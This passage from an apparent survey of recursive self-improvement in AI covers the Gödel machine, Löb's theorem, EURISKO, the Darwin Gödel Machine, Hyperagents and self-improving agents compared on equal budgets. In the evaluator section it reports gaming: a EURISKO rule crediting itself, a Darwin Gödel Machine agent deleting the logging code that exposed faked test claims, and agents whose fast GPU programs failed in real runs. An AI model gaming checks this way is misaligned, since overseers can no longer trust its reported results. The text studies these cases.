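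The proof searcher is a variant of Levin search. It runs short programs that write proofs and gives each a share of time based on its length. These programs can extend a proof only with an axiom, a valid inference or a recorded observation of the machine's own memory, so they cannot insert a false step.

A proof-writing program can also propose a replacement for the machine's software. The switch hands control to the replacement once the searcher has proved a statement of the form

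utility of switching at time *t*<sub>1</sub> > utility of not switching at time *t*<sub>1</sub>.

The statement refers to a future moment because checking the proof takes time. If that moment has already passed, the machine carries on as before. Once the replacement is in control, it can change nearly everything, including the proof searcher and the axioms. It can change the utility function only if the old utility function rates the change as an improvement.

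Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem assumes that the designers can write the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent. Under these conditions, any switch the machine makes has a higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find a different one, because the value of not switching already includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later.

The theorem is weaker than the word "global" suggests. It doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that it will do better than a machine with other axioms or another initial searcher. Consistent axioms can also be false. If they place a robot's only fuel depot to the north when it is to the south, the machine may prove that a rewrite is optimal and then run out of fuel.

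### Can it remove the huge constants?

Schmidhuber claims that the Gödel machine has a large advantage over the algorithms of Levin and Hutter. Their search procedures cannot change, so in his words they "always suffer" from slowdowns, which he puts at far more than 10<sup>1000</sup>. A Gödel machine can escape such a slowdown once it has proved that doing so is worthwhile.

The claim holds in favourable cases. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that starts with one of Hutter's general-purpose learners, which needs an enormous set-up phase before it acts. If one of the axioms is that pressing a certain lever always brings a reward, there is a short proof that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing. The machine also doesn't need to calculate the exact value of a change. Over a long life, doubling the speed of a subroutine can easily be worth the moment the edit takes.

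But the machine has to find its first proof with its original searcher, which has the same kind of constant as Levin search. If the shortest suitable proof-writing program has 100 bits, the search takes at least 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, times as long as running that program. Only later searches benefit from the rewrite. The machine therefore does well if it runs long enough for the rewrite to save more time than the first search took, or if its axioms make a useful proof very short. Schmidhuber ends by asking which theorems designers should add as axioms so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them. In a practical machine, then, part of the reduction in the constant would come from human knowledge.

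"Always" also applies only to those particular algorithms. A fixed interpreter that runs the Gödel machine's code benefits from every rewrite, and its only disadvantage is the overhead of interpretation. Under the wider boundary adopted above, however, the interpreter and the code together count as a self-improving system.

### Improvements that the machine cannot prove

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to express ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine has to ignore an improvement if the fact that the improvement helps is one of those unprovable truths. Hutter's algorithm is close to an example. The logician Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that the algorithm's proof system cannot prove the algorithm correct. Such a proof would also prove the system's own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible. So a Gödel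 machine with the same axioms could not prove that Hutter's algorithm always gives the right answer, though a mathematician who takes the axioms to be sound can see that it does.

Rice's theorem raises a similar worry, because it shows that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. Schmidhuber replies that the theorem covers infinitely many cases, whereas a machine with a limited life meets only finitely many events. He adds that if an improvement has no proof, humans cannot prove it either. The first reply is sound, although a finite number of cases can still be far too many to check. The second is weaker, because people often adopt changes without proof. Engineers, for example, try a new version and go back if it fails. The later Darwin Gödel Machine similarly replaces proof with tests on benchmarks.

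Tests can also miss a wrong rule. In a three-bit version of Lu's puzzle, suppose the hidden rule depends on the first two bits and a candidate rule depends only on the third. Both can give the same answers on 110, 101 and 011, so the candidate passes those three tests but fails on 100. Two programs that behave differently disagree on some input, so a test that separates them exists. But Lu proves that no program can produce such a test for every pair. Suppose one program always prints 0, and another prints 1 for input *n* if some third program stops within *n* steps, and 0 otherwise. These programs differ only if the third one stops, so a method that always found a separating test or reported that none exists would solve the halting problem.

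### Trusting a successor

When a machine replaces its own proof searcher, the old program has to justify relying on conclusions that the new one has not yet reached. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) recounts how Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013. It arises for an agent that builds a successor only if it can prove that doing so will achieve its goal. The successor follows the same rule and also acts only on what it can prove. To conclude that the successor's actions will be good, the first agent needs a general principle that any statement their proof system proves is true.

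A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out an agent proving that its own proof system is reliable. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, if a system can prove "if this system proves the statement, then the statement is true" for a particular statement, it can already prove that statement. Suppose the agent could prove, for every action, "if this system proves the action safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

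The agent could check each of its successor's proofs, but then the successor would save the agent little work. It could instead give the successor weaker axioms, which the agent's own system can prove sound. That successor would have to weaken the axioms again for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

The problem affects a single machine that edits itself as well as a chain of separate agents. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that such a machine cannot even affirm that the reasoning it used before the edit was sound, and suggests restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

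A Gödel machine can make some kinds of change despite Löb's theorem. It has to compare its future with a rewrite to its future without it, but doesn't have to prove its own consistency first. If a rewrite halves a subroutine's running time without changing its output, the machine may be able to prove that the saved time is worth having without assessing any future proof. A new proof searcher is harder to justify. Schmidhuber says that a proof of the switching statement automatically covers all later rewrites that follow from the switch. Because of Löb's theorem, the machine will probably often be unable to prove the statement when those rewrites rest on proofs from an equally strong system.

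Some later proposals require less than proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that have strong evidence for their beliefs and don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem can't be derived in its logic. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a system that estimates how likely a statement is and revises the estimate as new arguments appear, and finds it plausible that such a system could trust itself. Either approach might let a machine approve a successor as capable as itself, but the approval could be wrong, a risk the Gödel machine uses proofs to avoid.

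### No free lunch

Suppose each box in a row has a 50% chance of containing a prize, independently of the others, so opening some boxes reveals nothing about the rest. A searcher that rewrites its strategy after every box will find no more prizes on average than one that opens the same number of boxes from left to right. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, generalises this. Averaged over all possible problems on a finite set, all search methods that never repeat a test perform equally well.

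Schmidhuber answers that the theorem applies only when every possible problem is equally likely, which real problems are not. In Lu's puzzle, if all 12-bit strings are equally common, any *q* informative questions settle a share 2<sup>*q*−12</sup> of the inputs, so revising the list of questions cannot help. Revision helped in the experiment because most inputs came from a small family of strings. A self-improving system likewise needs a pattern that its past and future tasks share. A designer who already knows the pattern can build it into a fixed system, which then doesn't have to learn it.

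### What a closed system can gain

Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, asked on a mailing list about advanced AI whether a system can improve with no outside information. He wanted a simulated world where agents make themselves more intelligent without outside advice or an external test to select the best ones. He later posted a small self-improving program of his own, which he called "rather trivial". A reply in *A model of RSI* objected that program and data hardly differ, so the rewriting is "only an illusion" that disappears into a constant. This is the universal simulation argument again, and it is right about which tasks the program can do, but with constants as large as Levin's, it doesn't show which program finishes first.

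Another objection uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. *Complexity and Intelligence* lists it among the Gödel-inspired challenges to self-improving minds. A program that receives no input cannot print anything whose complexity is much greater than its own length, so it seems unable to design anything more complex than itself. According to a comment in *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self*, a machine can build only what it could already simulate with unlimited time and computing power, but the new machine may run much faster than the simulation. A system without input can therefore still improve a great deal, though only in speed.

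*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) formally models programs that create new programs, which should be better at creating programs. In simulations of a restricted version, the time the system needed grew with the logarithm of the number of candidate programs. For a million candidates, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, while testing them one by one, as in the earlier search for a 20-bit string, can take a million tests. Logarithmic time is therefore possible only if each step rules out a sizeable fraction of the remaining candidates.

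Some information cannot come from computation. Lu describes a person who privately chooses "yes" or "no" as the goal, while everything else the system can observe is the same in both cases. However long the system rewrites itself, it can only guess the choice until the person sends it one truthful message. A fixed system can use the message too, but it stores nothing, so it needs the message again for every task. A self-improving system can ask once and keep the answer. With the same access to outside help, a fixed program could eventually solve every problem that the self-improving one solves, but the self-improving one may solve them sooner because it has faster code or has kept what it learned.

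## How agents rewrite themselves, and whether a changing improver helps

Current agents don't prove that a change to their own code is an improvement, as the original Gödel machine does. They make the change and test it, in a loop of five steps:

1. Choose a parent, which is an existing version of the agent.
2. Propose a change to the parent's code and write it, producing a child.
3. Test the child on a set of tasks.
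4. Keep the child or discard it.
5. Store the child with its test results, so that later rounds can use both.

The improver handles step 2 and the evaluator handles steps 3 and 4. In most systems, people design the loop and it stays fixed during a run, so an agent can rewrite itself many times without changing how it chooses parents or decides what to keep.

### EURISKO

EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University in the late 1970s and early 1980s, was an early program that could change its own improver. It consisted largely of heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding promising ideas in a subject. EURISKO stored its heuristics in a form that other heuristics could examine and edit, so they could improve one another as well as ideas. Each heuristic had a numerical "worth", which rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery.

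One new rule soon had nearly the highest worth possible. Lenat found that whenever other rules made a valuable discovery, it added its own name to the list of discoverers. He had trouble preventing this kind of behavior because the rules could edit any safeguard he wrote in the same code, so he eventually put a small part of the program beyond their reach. Another rule called for deleting all machine-made rules on the grounds that they were bad. It was machine-made itself and happened to be among the first that EURISKO deleted.

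Lenat also used the program to design fleets for a space-combat game, and won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. But he reviewed its results along the way and gave himself about 60% of the credit. In 1984, he and John Seely Brown argued that an earlier program of his, AM, had worked largely because its programming language suited mathematics, so a small change to a short piece of code often produced another meaningful mathematical idea. Elsewhere, most small changes to a program break it. Language models reduce this problem because they can propose sensible changes to ordinary code.

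### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple coding agent that has a frozen model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent is itself made of code files, so improving itself is another coding task.

In each round, the machine picks a parent at random from its stored agents. Every agent has some chance, but the odds are higher for those with higher test scores and fewer working children. A fixed procedure analyses the parent's test logs and proposes one new feature, which the parent then writes into its own code. The child attempts ten test tasks, and only promising children attempt more. The machine stores any child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a later descendant may need a feature that did not help at first.

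After 80 rounds of self-modification, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which has programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The model's weights never changed, so the gains came from the scaffold (the code around the model), which acquired better editing tools and a way to handle long inputs. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the system improves further with more computing power.

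The machine outperformed a version in which the starting agent wrote every change, which suggests that a changing improver helps, at least in coding. It also outperformed a version without an archive, in which each new agent replaced the last. Both results depend on an overlap between two coding skills. An agent that gets better at repairing other people's code probably gets better at editing its own.

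### Choosing parents by their descendants

An agent's own score is an imperfect guide to how good its descendants will be. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, therefore chooses parents by the results of their whole family line. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this measure "clade-level metaproductivity". In biology, a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants.

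The Huxley-Gödel Machine adds up the tasks that an agent and all its descendants have passed and failed, as *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Suppose agent A passed 12 of its 20 tasks (60%) and its children passed 18 of 60, while agent B passed 8 of 20 (40%) and its children passed 36 of 60. A has the better score of its own. With the children included, however, A's line has passed 30 of 80 tasks (37.5%) and B's has passed 44 of 80 (55%), so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B.

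It says "usually" because the choice involves chance. For each agent, the machine draws a random success rate from the distribution

Beta(κ(1 + passes), κ(1 + failures)),

and picks the agent with the highest draw. With few results the distribution is wide, so a little-tested line sometimes wins. A larger κ makes the distributions narrower and such surprises rarer. The machine also limits how fast the archive grows. It creates a new agent only when the total number of test results, raised to a power α between 0 and 1, is at least the number of agents. With α = 0.5, an archive of 20 agents needs 400 results before it gets another. Until then, the machine runs more tests on the agents it has.

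Adding up passes measures how well a lineage performs, not how much it improves. An agent that passes 60% of its tasks and has children that also pass 60% ranks above one that passes 20% and has children that pass 50%, although only the second lineage has improved.

Liu and colleagues changed the proposal step instead. In earlier machines, the improver usually sees a single failed attempt, but in theirs it can also see two attempts by the same agent at different tasks, or attempts by two agents at the same task. Suppose a failed task depends on ten parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. An improver that picks a part at random has a one-in-ten chance of finding it. If a second task failed for the same reason and shares only three of those parts, the chance rises to one in three. With this method, a small open model's score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. However, people designed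 the method, and the machine cannot revise it.

### Hyperagents

Outside coding, an agent that gets better at its task doesn't also get better at improving itself. Learning to write better poetry, for example, doesn't make it better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the part that does the task and the improver in a single program, called a hyperagent, and lets the improver edit all of it, including its own code. In the main experiments, people still set the rules for choosing which agents to modify and for testing the new versions.

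The starting program was deliberately simple. Its task part sent each task to a frozen model once and returned the answer. Its improver received the code, the earlier test results and the number of rounds left, and was allowed to change anything.

The main experiment used two tasks at once. In paper review, the agent read an AI research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In robot reward design, it wrote the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. Agents practised on formulas for walking forward, but in the final test they had to write one that would get the robot to raise its body as high as possible. Each method had five runs of 100 rounds. The table gives median scores on the final test, with 95% confidence intervals.

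| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents, improver held fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
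| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than the same system with a fixed improver in both subjects. But the starting agent scored 0.0 in paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so that score doesn't measure how well the model judges papers. On a balanced set of papers, random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. Much of the gap between 0.0 and 0.710 may come from learning to use the right format. The format problem could also have affected the robot scores. An agent that failed a short first test in either subject received zero for all the remaining training tasks in both, so an agent with a good reward formula could have received zero for it because its reviews were badly formatted.

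The comparison with the hand-customised machine is more informative, because its improver was fixed but suited to the subjects. That machine scored 0.590 and 0.348, and the differences from hyperagents were not statistically significant. This supports the claim that an editable improver can replace human customisation, but not that it outperforms a good fixed improver. Five runs are too few to rule out a real difference, because an exact version of the statistical test used can give a p-value below 0.05 only if one method scores higher in all five pairs of runs. The robots did behave differently. Hyperagents almost always wrote formulas that made the robot jump, while the customised machine often wrote formulas that only made it stand tall.

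### Moving the improver to a new subject

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the improver itself had become better by moving it to a subject it had never worked on, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. Each improver produced new task agents for 50 rounds without changing itself. Their measure, improvement@50, is the best resulting agent's test score minus the starting agent's score.

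| What came from the earlier runs | Improvement@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task part only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Improver only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

This is the swap test that Chen and colleagues ask for, and the best evidence in *Hyperagents* that rewriting the improver made it more effective. Agents from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same subject, so their advantage did not transfer.

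The improvers had acquired a record of scores from earlier rounds and a memory of what had worked. According to one stored note, the 55th version was the most accurate reviewer, at 63%, but too harsh. According to another, a later version overcorrected, accepting 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. Such notes are useful in any subject. However, the starting agent in mathematics also scored 0.0 because of its output format, so the test again rewards an improver for fixing the format.

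The advantage was much smaller in a longer experiment, where the improvers could keep changing and the runs lasted 200 rounds. Systems that began with a hyperagent from the earlier runs reached 0.640, and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out the 100-round runs that produced those hyperagents. Under the break-even rule, those runs are worthwhile only if the improver saves enough rounds on later subjects.

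The method can also improve on a competent starting point. Starting with an existing human-made grader as the task part and a transferred improver, a 200-round run raised accuracy on the full grading benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that the models, tasks and tests all stayed fixed, and that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

The frozen model can also set a limit that no improver can exceed. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), one frozen model played text-based games, rewrote its scaffold, and rewrote its strategy for rewriting it. Progress rose by 39.3 percentage points in one game and by 15 to 33 points in three others. In NetHack, a much harder game, progress did not improve, because the model was too weak and the scores gave it too little to learn from. The gains are relative to the starting scaffold, so they don't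 show how much the changing strategy contributed.

### An eight-day run

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI, a company that sells research agents, ran a system called AIDE² for eight days without human intervention. AIDE² rewrites an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training models and improving algorithms. Another agent, which Weco had developed over two years, proposed every rewrite and did not change during the run. So despite the paper's title, the main run tests self-improvement with a fixed improver.

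Every version of the research agent had the same dollar budget for each task. It could see public scores while it worked, but hidden scores determined its grade. AIDE² kept a rewrite only if its grade beat the best so far, and the next proposal started from that version. It accepted seven of 99 proposals, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of Weco's own agent.

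Since AIDE² had used those grades to choose between versions, Srikanth and colleagues also tested three versions on four outside benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Start | Step 47 | Step 85 | Weco's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
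| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

The final agent did better than the starting one on all four, so selection alone doesn't explain the improvement. Most of the improvement came by step 47, and after that only the programming-contest score clearly rose.

The starting agent always built on its best solution so far and put its entire history into many of its prompts. The final agent divided its attempts among five general strategies and read a short summary instead of the full history. Its typical prompts were between 7 and about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, which left more of the budget for further attempts. It also had a rule for avoiding solutions that scored high by luck, but the rule never changed which solution the agent chose. AIDE² accepts or rejects each rewrite as a whole, so useless parts can remain alongside useful ones.

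A better scaffold can sometimes make up for a weaker model. In programming contests with a budget of $20 a run, the cheap model used during the eight days scored 1,858 with the final scaffold, while Claude Fable 5, a much more expensive model, scored 1,796 with the starting scaffold. But on the machine-learning contests, the final scaffold gave Fable 5 no measurable gain.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested a changed improver, in what they call an "ignition test". They had the version from step 47 and Weco's agent each try to improve that version further, in three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for Weco's. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for Weco's. But the runs varied so much that the researchers call the result inconclusive.

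The result fits the wider literature. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them. It finds no study that establishes that improvement reliably accelerates.

### When the evaluator is wrong

A self-improvement loop works only as well as its tests can identify better agents. An agent that solves half of all tasks on average will pass at least seven out of ten about 17% of the time by luck. Testing many agents makes this worse. If 20 identical agents each solve 30% of tasks on average, and each is tested on a different random set of 50, the highest score will average about 42%. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, point out this problem in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, where agents that happen to get easier tasks score higher. They instead test every agent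 on the same tasks, which makes the scores comparable but doesn't remove the luck within each attempt.

Noise also makes the number of accepted changes a poor sign of progress. Chen and colleagues calculate that a loop testing 99 useless changes accepts about four of them. AIDE² accepted seven changes in its main run, and two and four in two further runs, an average of just over four. That is about what luck would produce, so the case for real improvement depends on the outside benchmarks.

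Overfitting is a different error, in which an agent improves on the test tasks but not on others. About a quarter of the proposals that AIDE² graded and rejected had beaten the current best version on the public scores. A loop without hidden tests might have accepted them. Even hidden tests become less reliable as a loop uses them to choose between more versions.

Agents can also game the score, as EURISKO's rule did. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers tried to use it to stop agents from claiming to have run tests when they hadn't. They added markers to the records of real tool use so that a checking program could spot fakes. One agent removed the code that logged the markers and got a perfect score without fixing the problem.

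Self-improvement doesn't always make gaming more common. Srikanth and colleagues asked agents to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. They counted a case as gaming if a program was faster in an isolated test but crashed or lost more than half its speed-up in a real training run. The gaming rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, even though AIDE² had not selected for this. The final agent also fixed a faulty scoring script that had failed every case in a task whenever one case failed. The fix was legitimate, but it can raise an agent's grade without improving its solutions.

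An accurate test can still become useless if it is too easy. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can measure. Fu and colleagues describe a system that avoids this by improving a reviewing agent along with the coding agent, although this again risks making the evaluator more lenient.

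Even an evaluator that is right most of the time can produce no lasting progress. Suppose 70% of accepted changes make an agent 10% faster and the other 30% make it 20% slower. The average change is a gain of

0.7 × 10% − 0.3 × 20% = 1%.

But speeds multiply from round to round, so typical growth depends on the product of the changes:

1.1<sup>0.7</sup> × 0.8<sup>0.3</sup> ≈ 0.9998.

That is a loss of about 0.02% a round. After 100 rounds, a run with exactly 70 good changes and 30 bad ones ends at 0.98 times its starting speed. A run with 75 good changes ends nearly five times as fast as it started, and one with 65 ends at a fifth of its starting speed. The average over many runs is 2.7 times the starting speed, because a few lucky runs pull it up.

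A better evaluator changes this result even if the proposals themselves don't improve. If it rejects enough harmful changes to raise the share of accepted changes that are good from 70% to 80%, typical growth rises to 3.2% a round, and a typical run of 100 accepted changes makes the agent about 24 times as fast. An archive also helps because the system can return to an earlier version, but only if a later test shows that the newer one is worse.

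## Self-improving agents against simpler methods on the same budget

Several of the experiments above compared a self-improving agent with its starting version but didn't count the computation used to improve it. A customer who sends an agent one task after another pays for all the computation, including rewrites that fail their tests. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang and colleagues measured this total in tokens. They gave agents tasks in a fixed order and recorded whether each attempt succeeded before letting the agent learn from it. An agent could practise on an old task afterwards, but this didn't change its original score, and the practice counted towards its token total.

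One stream had 105 repository tasks, in seven chains of 15 successive changes to a software project. Agents kept what they learned until the end of each chain, then lost it. The other stream had the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of unrelated jobs that an agent does by typing commands into a computer. Agents kept what they learned throughout this stream.

Six methods were run on both streams with two frozen models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, all starting from the same scaffold. The static agent made no changes to it. ReasoningBank saved lessons from finished tasks and looked up relevant ones later. EvoSkill wrote folders of skills, while Meta-Harness and RRSI rewrote the scaffold's code, and all three tested their changes by rerunning recent tasks. The simplest learner kept a single note of at most 2,048 tokens. After every four tasks, the model read excerpts from its recent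 failures and rewrote the note, without testing whether the new version helped.

The table gives the share of tasks solved, with the total number of tokens in millions in brackets.

| Method | Repository, DeepSeek | Repository, Luna | Terminal, DeepSeek | Terminal, Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 43.8% (488) | 38.1% (180) | 69.7% (186) | 66.3% (79) |
| ReasoningBank | 40.0% (521) | 37.1% (191) | 69.7% (199) | 67.4% (85) |
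| Meta-Harness | 45.7% (977) | 40.0% (496) | 77.5% (763) | 65.2% (318) |
| EvoSkill | 41.0% (1,167) | 40.0% (612) | 71.9% (899) | 68.5% (359) |
| RRSI | 44.8% (1,093) | 39.0% (574) | 74.2% (606) | 61.8% (454) |
| Single note | 48.6% (493) | 41.0% (157) | 78.7% (215) | 68.5% (87) |

Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI used between 2.0 and 5.8 times as many tokens as the static agent. Their average solve rates were 2.6, 0.9 and 0.5 percentage points higher, respectively, but each did worse than the static agent in one of the four settings. The note-keeping agent's average solve rate was 4.7 points higher than the static agent's, with 3.6% more tokens. With Luna on the repository tasks, it used 12.6% fewer tokens than the static agent because it finished its tasks with less work.

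The note-keeping agent is also a self-improving system, because its notes carry over to later tasks. So the experiment favours self-improvement that uses fewer resources over self-improvement that uses more, and doesn't support keeping a system fixed. It provides little evidence about recursion, because the note-keeping agent's improver, a fixed prompt and schedule, never changed. Zhang and colleagues use "recursive self-improvement" for any agent that updates its stored state from its own experience, a much wider definition than the one above.

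The differences in accuracy are less certain than the differences in token use. On the DeepSeek terminal stream, the note-keeping agent solved 70 tasks, Meta-Harness 69 and the static agent 62. If every task had a 70% chance of success, luck would typically move a score on 89 tasks by about five percentage points, though by less if some tasks are always easy and others always hard. Zhang and colleagues ran each combination once, in one order. Repeated runs could easily reverse the note-keeping agent's one-task lead over Meta-Harness, but not a threefold difference in tokens.

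### Where the tokens went

Testing accounted for 75% of the tokens Meta-Harness used for improvement, 78% of EvoSkill's and 94% of RRSI's. On the DeepSeek terminal stream, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens retesting sets of skills it already had, compared with 182 million on the 89 tasks themselves. After task 68, it retested three of these sets on four old tasks, then made two more attempts to find a failure it could learn from. Both attempts succeeded, so it proposed nothing. That round used 58 million tokens, about as many as 28 ordinary tasks.

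Meta-Harness ran some tests that could not have changed its scaffold. After task 72 of one run, for example, it used about 600,000 tokens testing a replacement, even though the current scaffold had a perfect score on the recent tasks and a replacement had to score higher to be accepted. More than half of its improvement tokens went to versions that it never used on a later task.

Part of this waste comes from how Zhang and colleagues adapted the methods. EvoSkill's original procedure tests on a fixed set of tasks, so it doesn't have to retest old skills whenever the recent tasks change. But even without the retesting, EvoSkill would have used about 401 million tokens on the DeepSeek terminal stream, 2.2 times as many as the static agent. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of cost, because about 98% of the improvement tokens in Meta-Harness and EvoSkill were text that the model read,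 some of it repeated, and providers often charge less for repeated text.

If testing is the main cost, cheaper tests could change the result. Instead of fully testing each proposed change, Fu and colleagues had another language model judge which of two changes looked better. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) used no task scores at all during the search. Its agents rewrote themselves after reading records of earlier rewrites. One search cost $4.03 and produced a scaffold that solved 82.0% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, matching the best of nine scaffolds in a public comparison. On a different coding benchmark, an agent scored 5.0 points higher than the starting agent and cost 38.5% less to run on tasks that both solved. If a $4.03 search brought the same saving to tasks that cost ten cents each, it would pay for itself after about 105 tasks.

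### Paying back 578 million tokens

By the break-even rule, an expensive improvement can still be worthwhile if the agent uses it for long enough. The DeepSeek terminal stream shows how long that might be. Meta-Harness used 578.45 million tokens on improvement. Its task runs then used 184.13 million, compared with 185.55 million for the static agent. The saving was 1.42 million tokens over 89 tasks, or about 16,000 a task. If Meta-Harness stopped updating and kept saving at that rate, it would need

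578.45 million ÷ (1.42 million ÷ 89) ≈ 36,000

further tasks to recover the cost. The skill searches described earlier, each for a single repeated task, needed a median of 45 reuses.

This figure doesn't account for accuracy, and it depends heavily on a saving of only 0.8%, which another run might not reproduce. It also averages over every scaffold that Meta-Harness used during the stream. The last scaffold may have been better than average. If it saved 10% of the tokens on each task, the figure would fall to about 2,800 tasks.

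The wait is also shorter if we count tokens per solved task. Meta-Harness solved seven more tasks than the static agent, so once improvement stops it uses 2.67 million tokens per solved task, compared with the static agent's 2.99 million. It also uses 30 million fewer tokens over 89 tasks than the note-keeping agent, which had longer task runs and nearly the same accuracy.

| Meta-Harness compared with | Measure | Further tasks to break even |
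|---|---|---|
| Static agent | Tokens used | About 36,000 |
| Static agent | Tokens per solved task | About 2,200 |
| Note-keeping agent | Tokens used | About 1,600 |

All three figures apply only if Meta-Harness stops updating. If it kept updating at the same rate, it would use 6.5 million tokens per task on improvement, about three times what the task itself needs, and would fall further behind.

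The note looks less useful by the same measure. On the repository tasks, the note-keeping agent used fewer tokens per solved task than the static agent with both models. On the terminal tasks, it solved more tasks but used slightly more tokens per solved task: 3.07 million against 2.99 million with DeepSeek, and 1.43 million against 1.34 million with Luna.

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) examined question-answering agents designed by a language model. It calculated how many questions an agent must answer before its cost per correct answer, including the cost of designing it, falls below that of the best human-made agent. On two of four sets of questions, this took about 15,000 questions. On the other two, it would never happen. One of these was a set of mathematics problems, where the best designs answered 52% to 54% of test questions correctly,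 compared with 38% for the human-made agent. The new agents also cost more to run on every question, which outweighed their gain in accuracy.

### More attempts instead of a better scaffold

The static agent in *The RSI Tax* used far fewer tokens than most of the systems it was compared with. A stronger baseline would use as many tokens as those systems by making extra attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, testing three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and allowing each method five rounds. They used either no tests or the benchmark's own tests. With the benchmark's tests, a task counted as solved if any of five attempts passed. The table averages the results over the three models.

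| Method | Solved without tests | Solved with tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Rewriting one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Rewriting the scaffold separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without tests, rewriting the shared scaffold did worse on average than leaving it alone. One model, GPT-5.4, had its score fall from 75.3% to 69.7%. With tests, the rewriting methods and retrying both did much better than a single attempt. With one attempt per task, the agent solved 69.7% using the rewritten scaffold, only 2.1 points more than with the original.

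This comparison leaves out an advantage of rewritten scaffolds. An agent can reuse one on new tasks with no extra compute, whereas repeated sampling needs five attempts at each task. But Wang and colleagues found that the rewritten scaffolds did not carry over well to tasks other than those used to develop them. Repeated sampling is also limited, because few tasks outside benchmarks come with tests that can identify the right answer.

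Memory often looks less useful when the fixed agent gets the same budget. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) tested three ways of giving web agents memories or skills, including ReasoningBank. A plain agent that used the same number of tokens on extra steps matched or beat all three on overall success. These methods helped on some kinds of website, and results varied enough between runs to affect the comparison.

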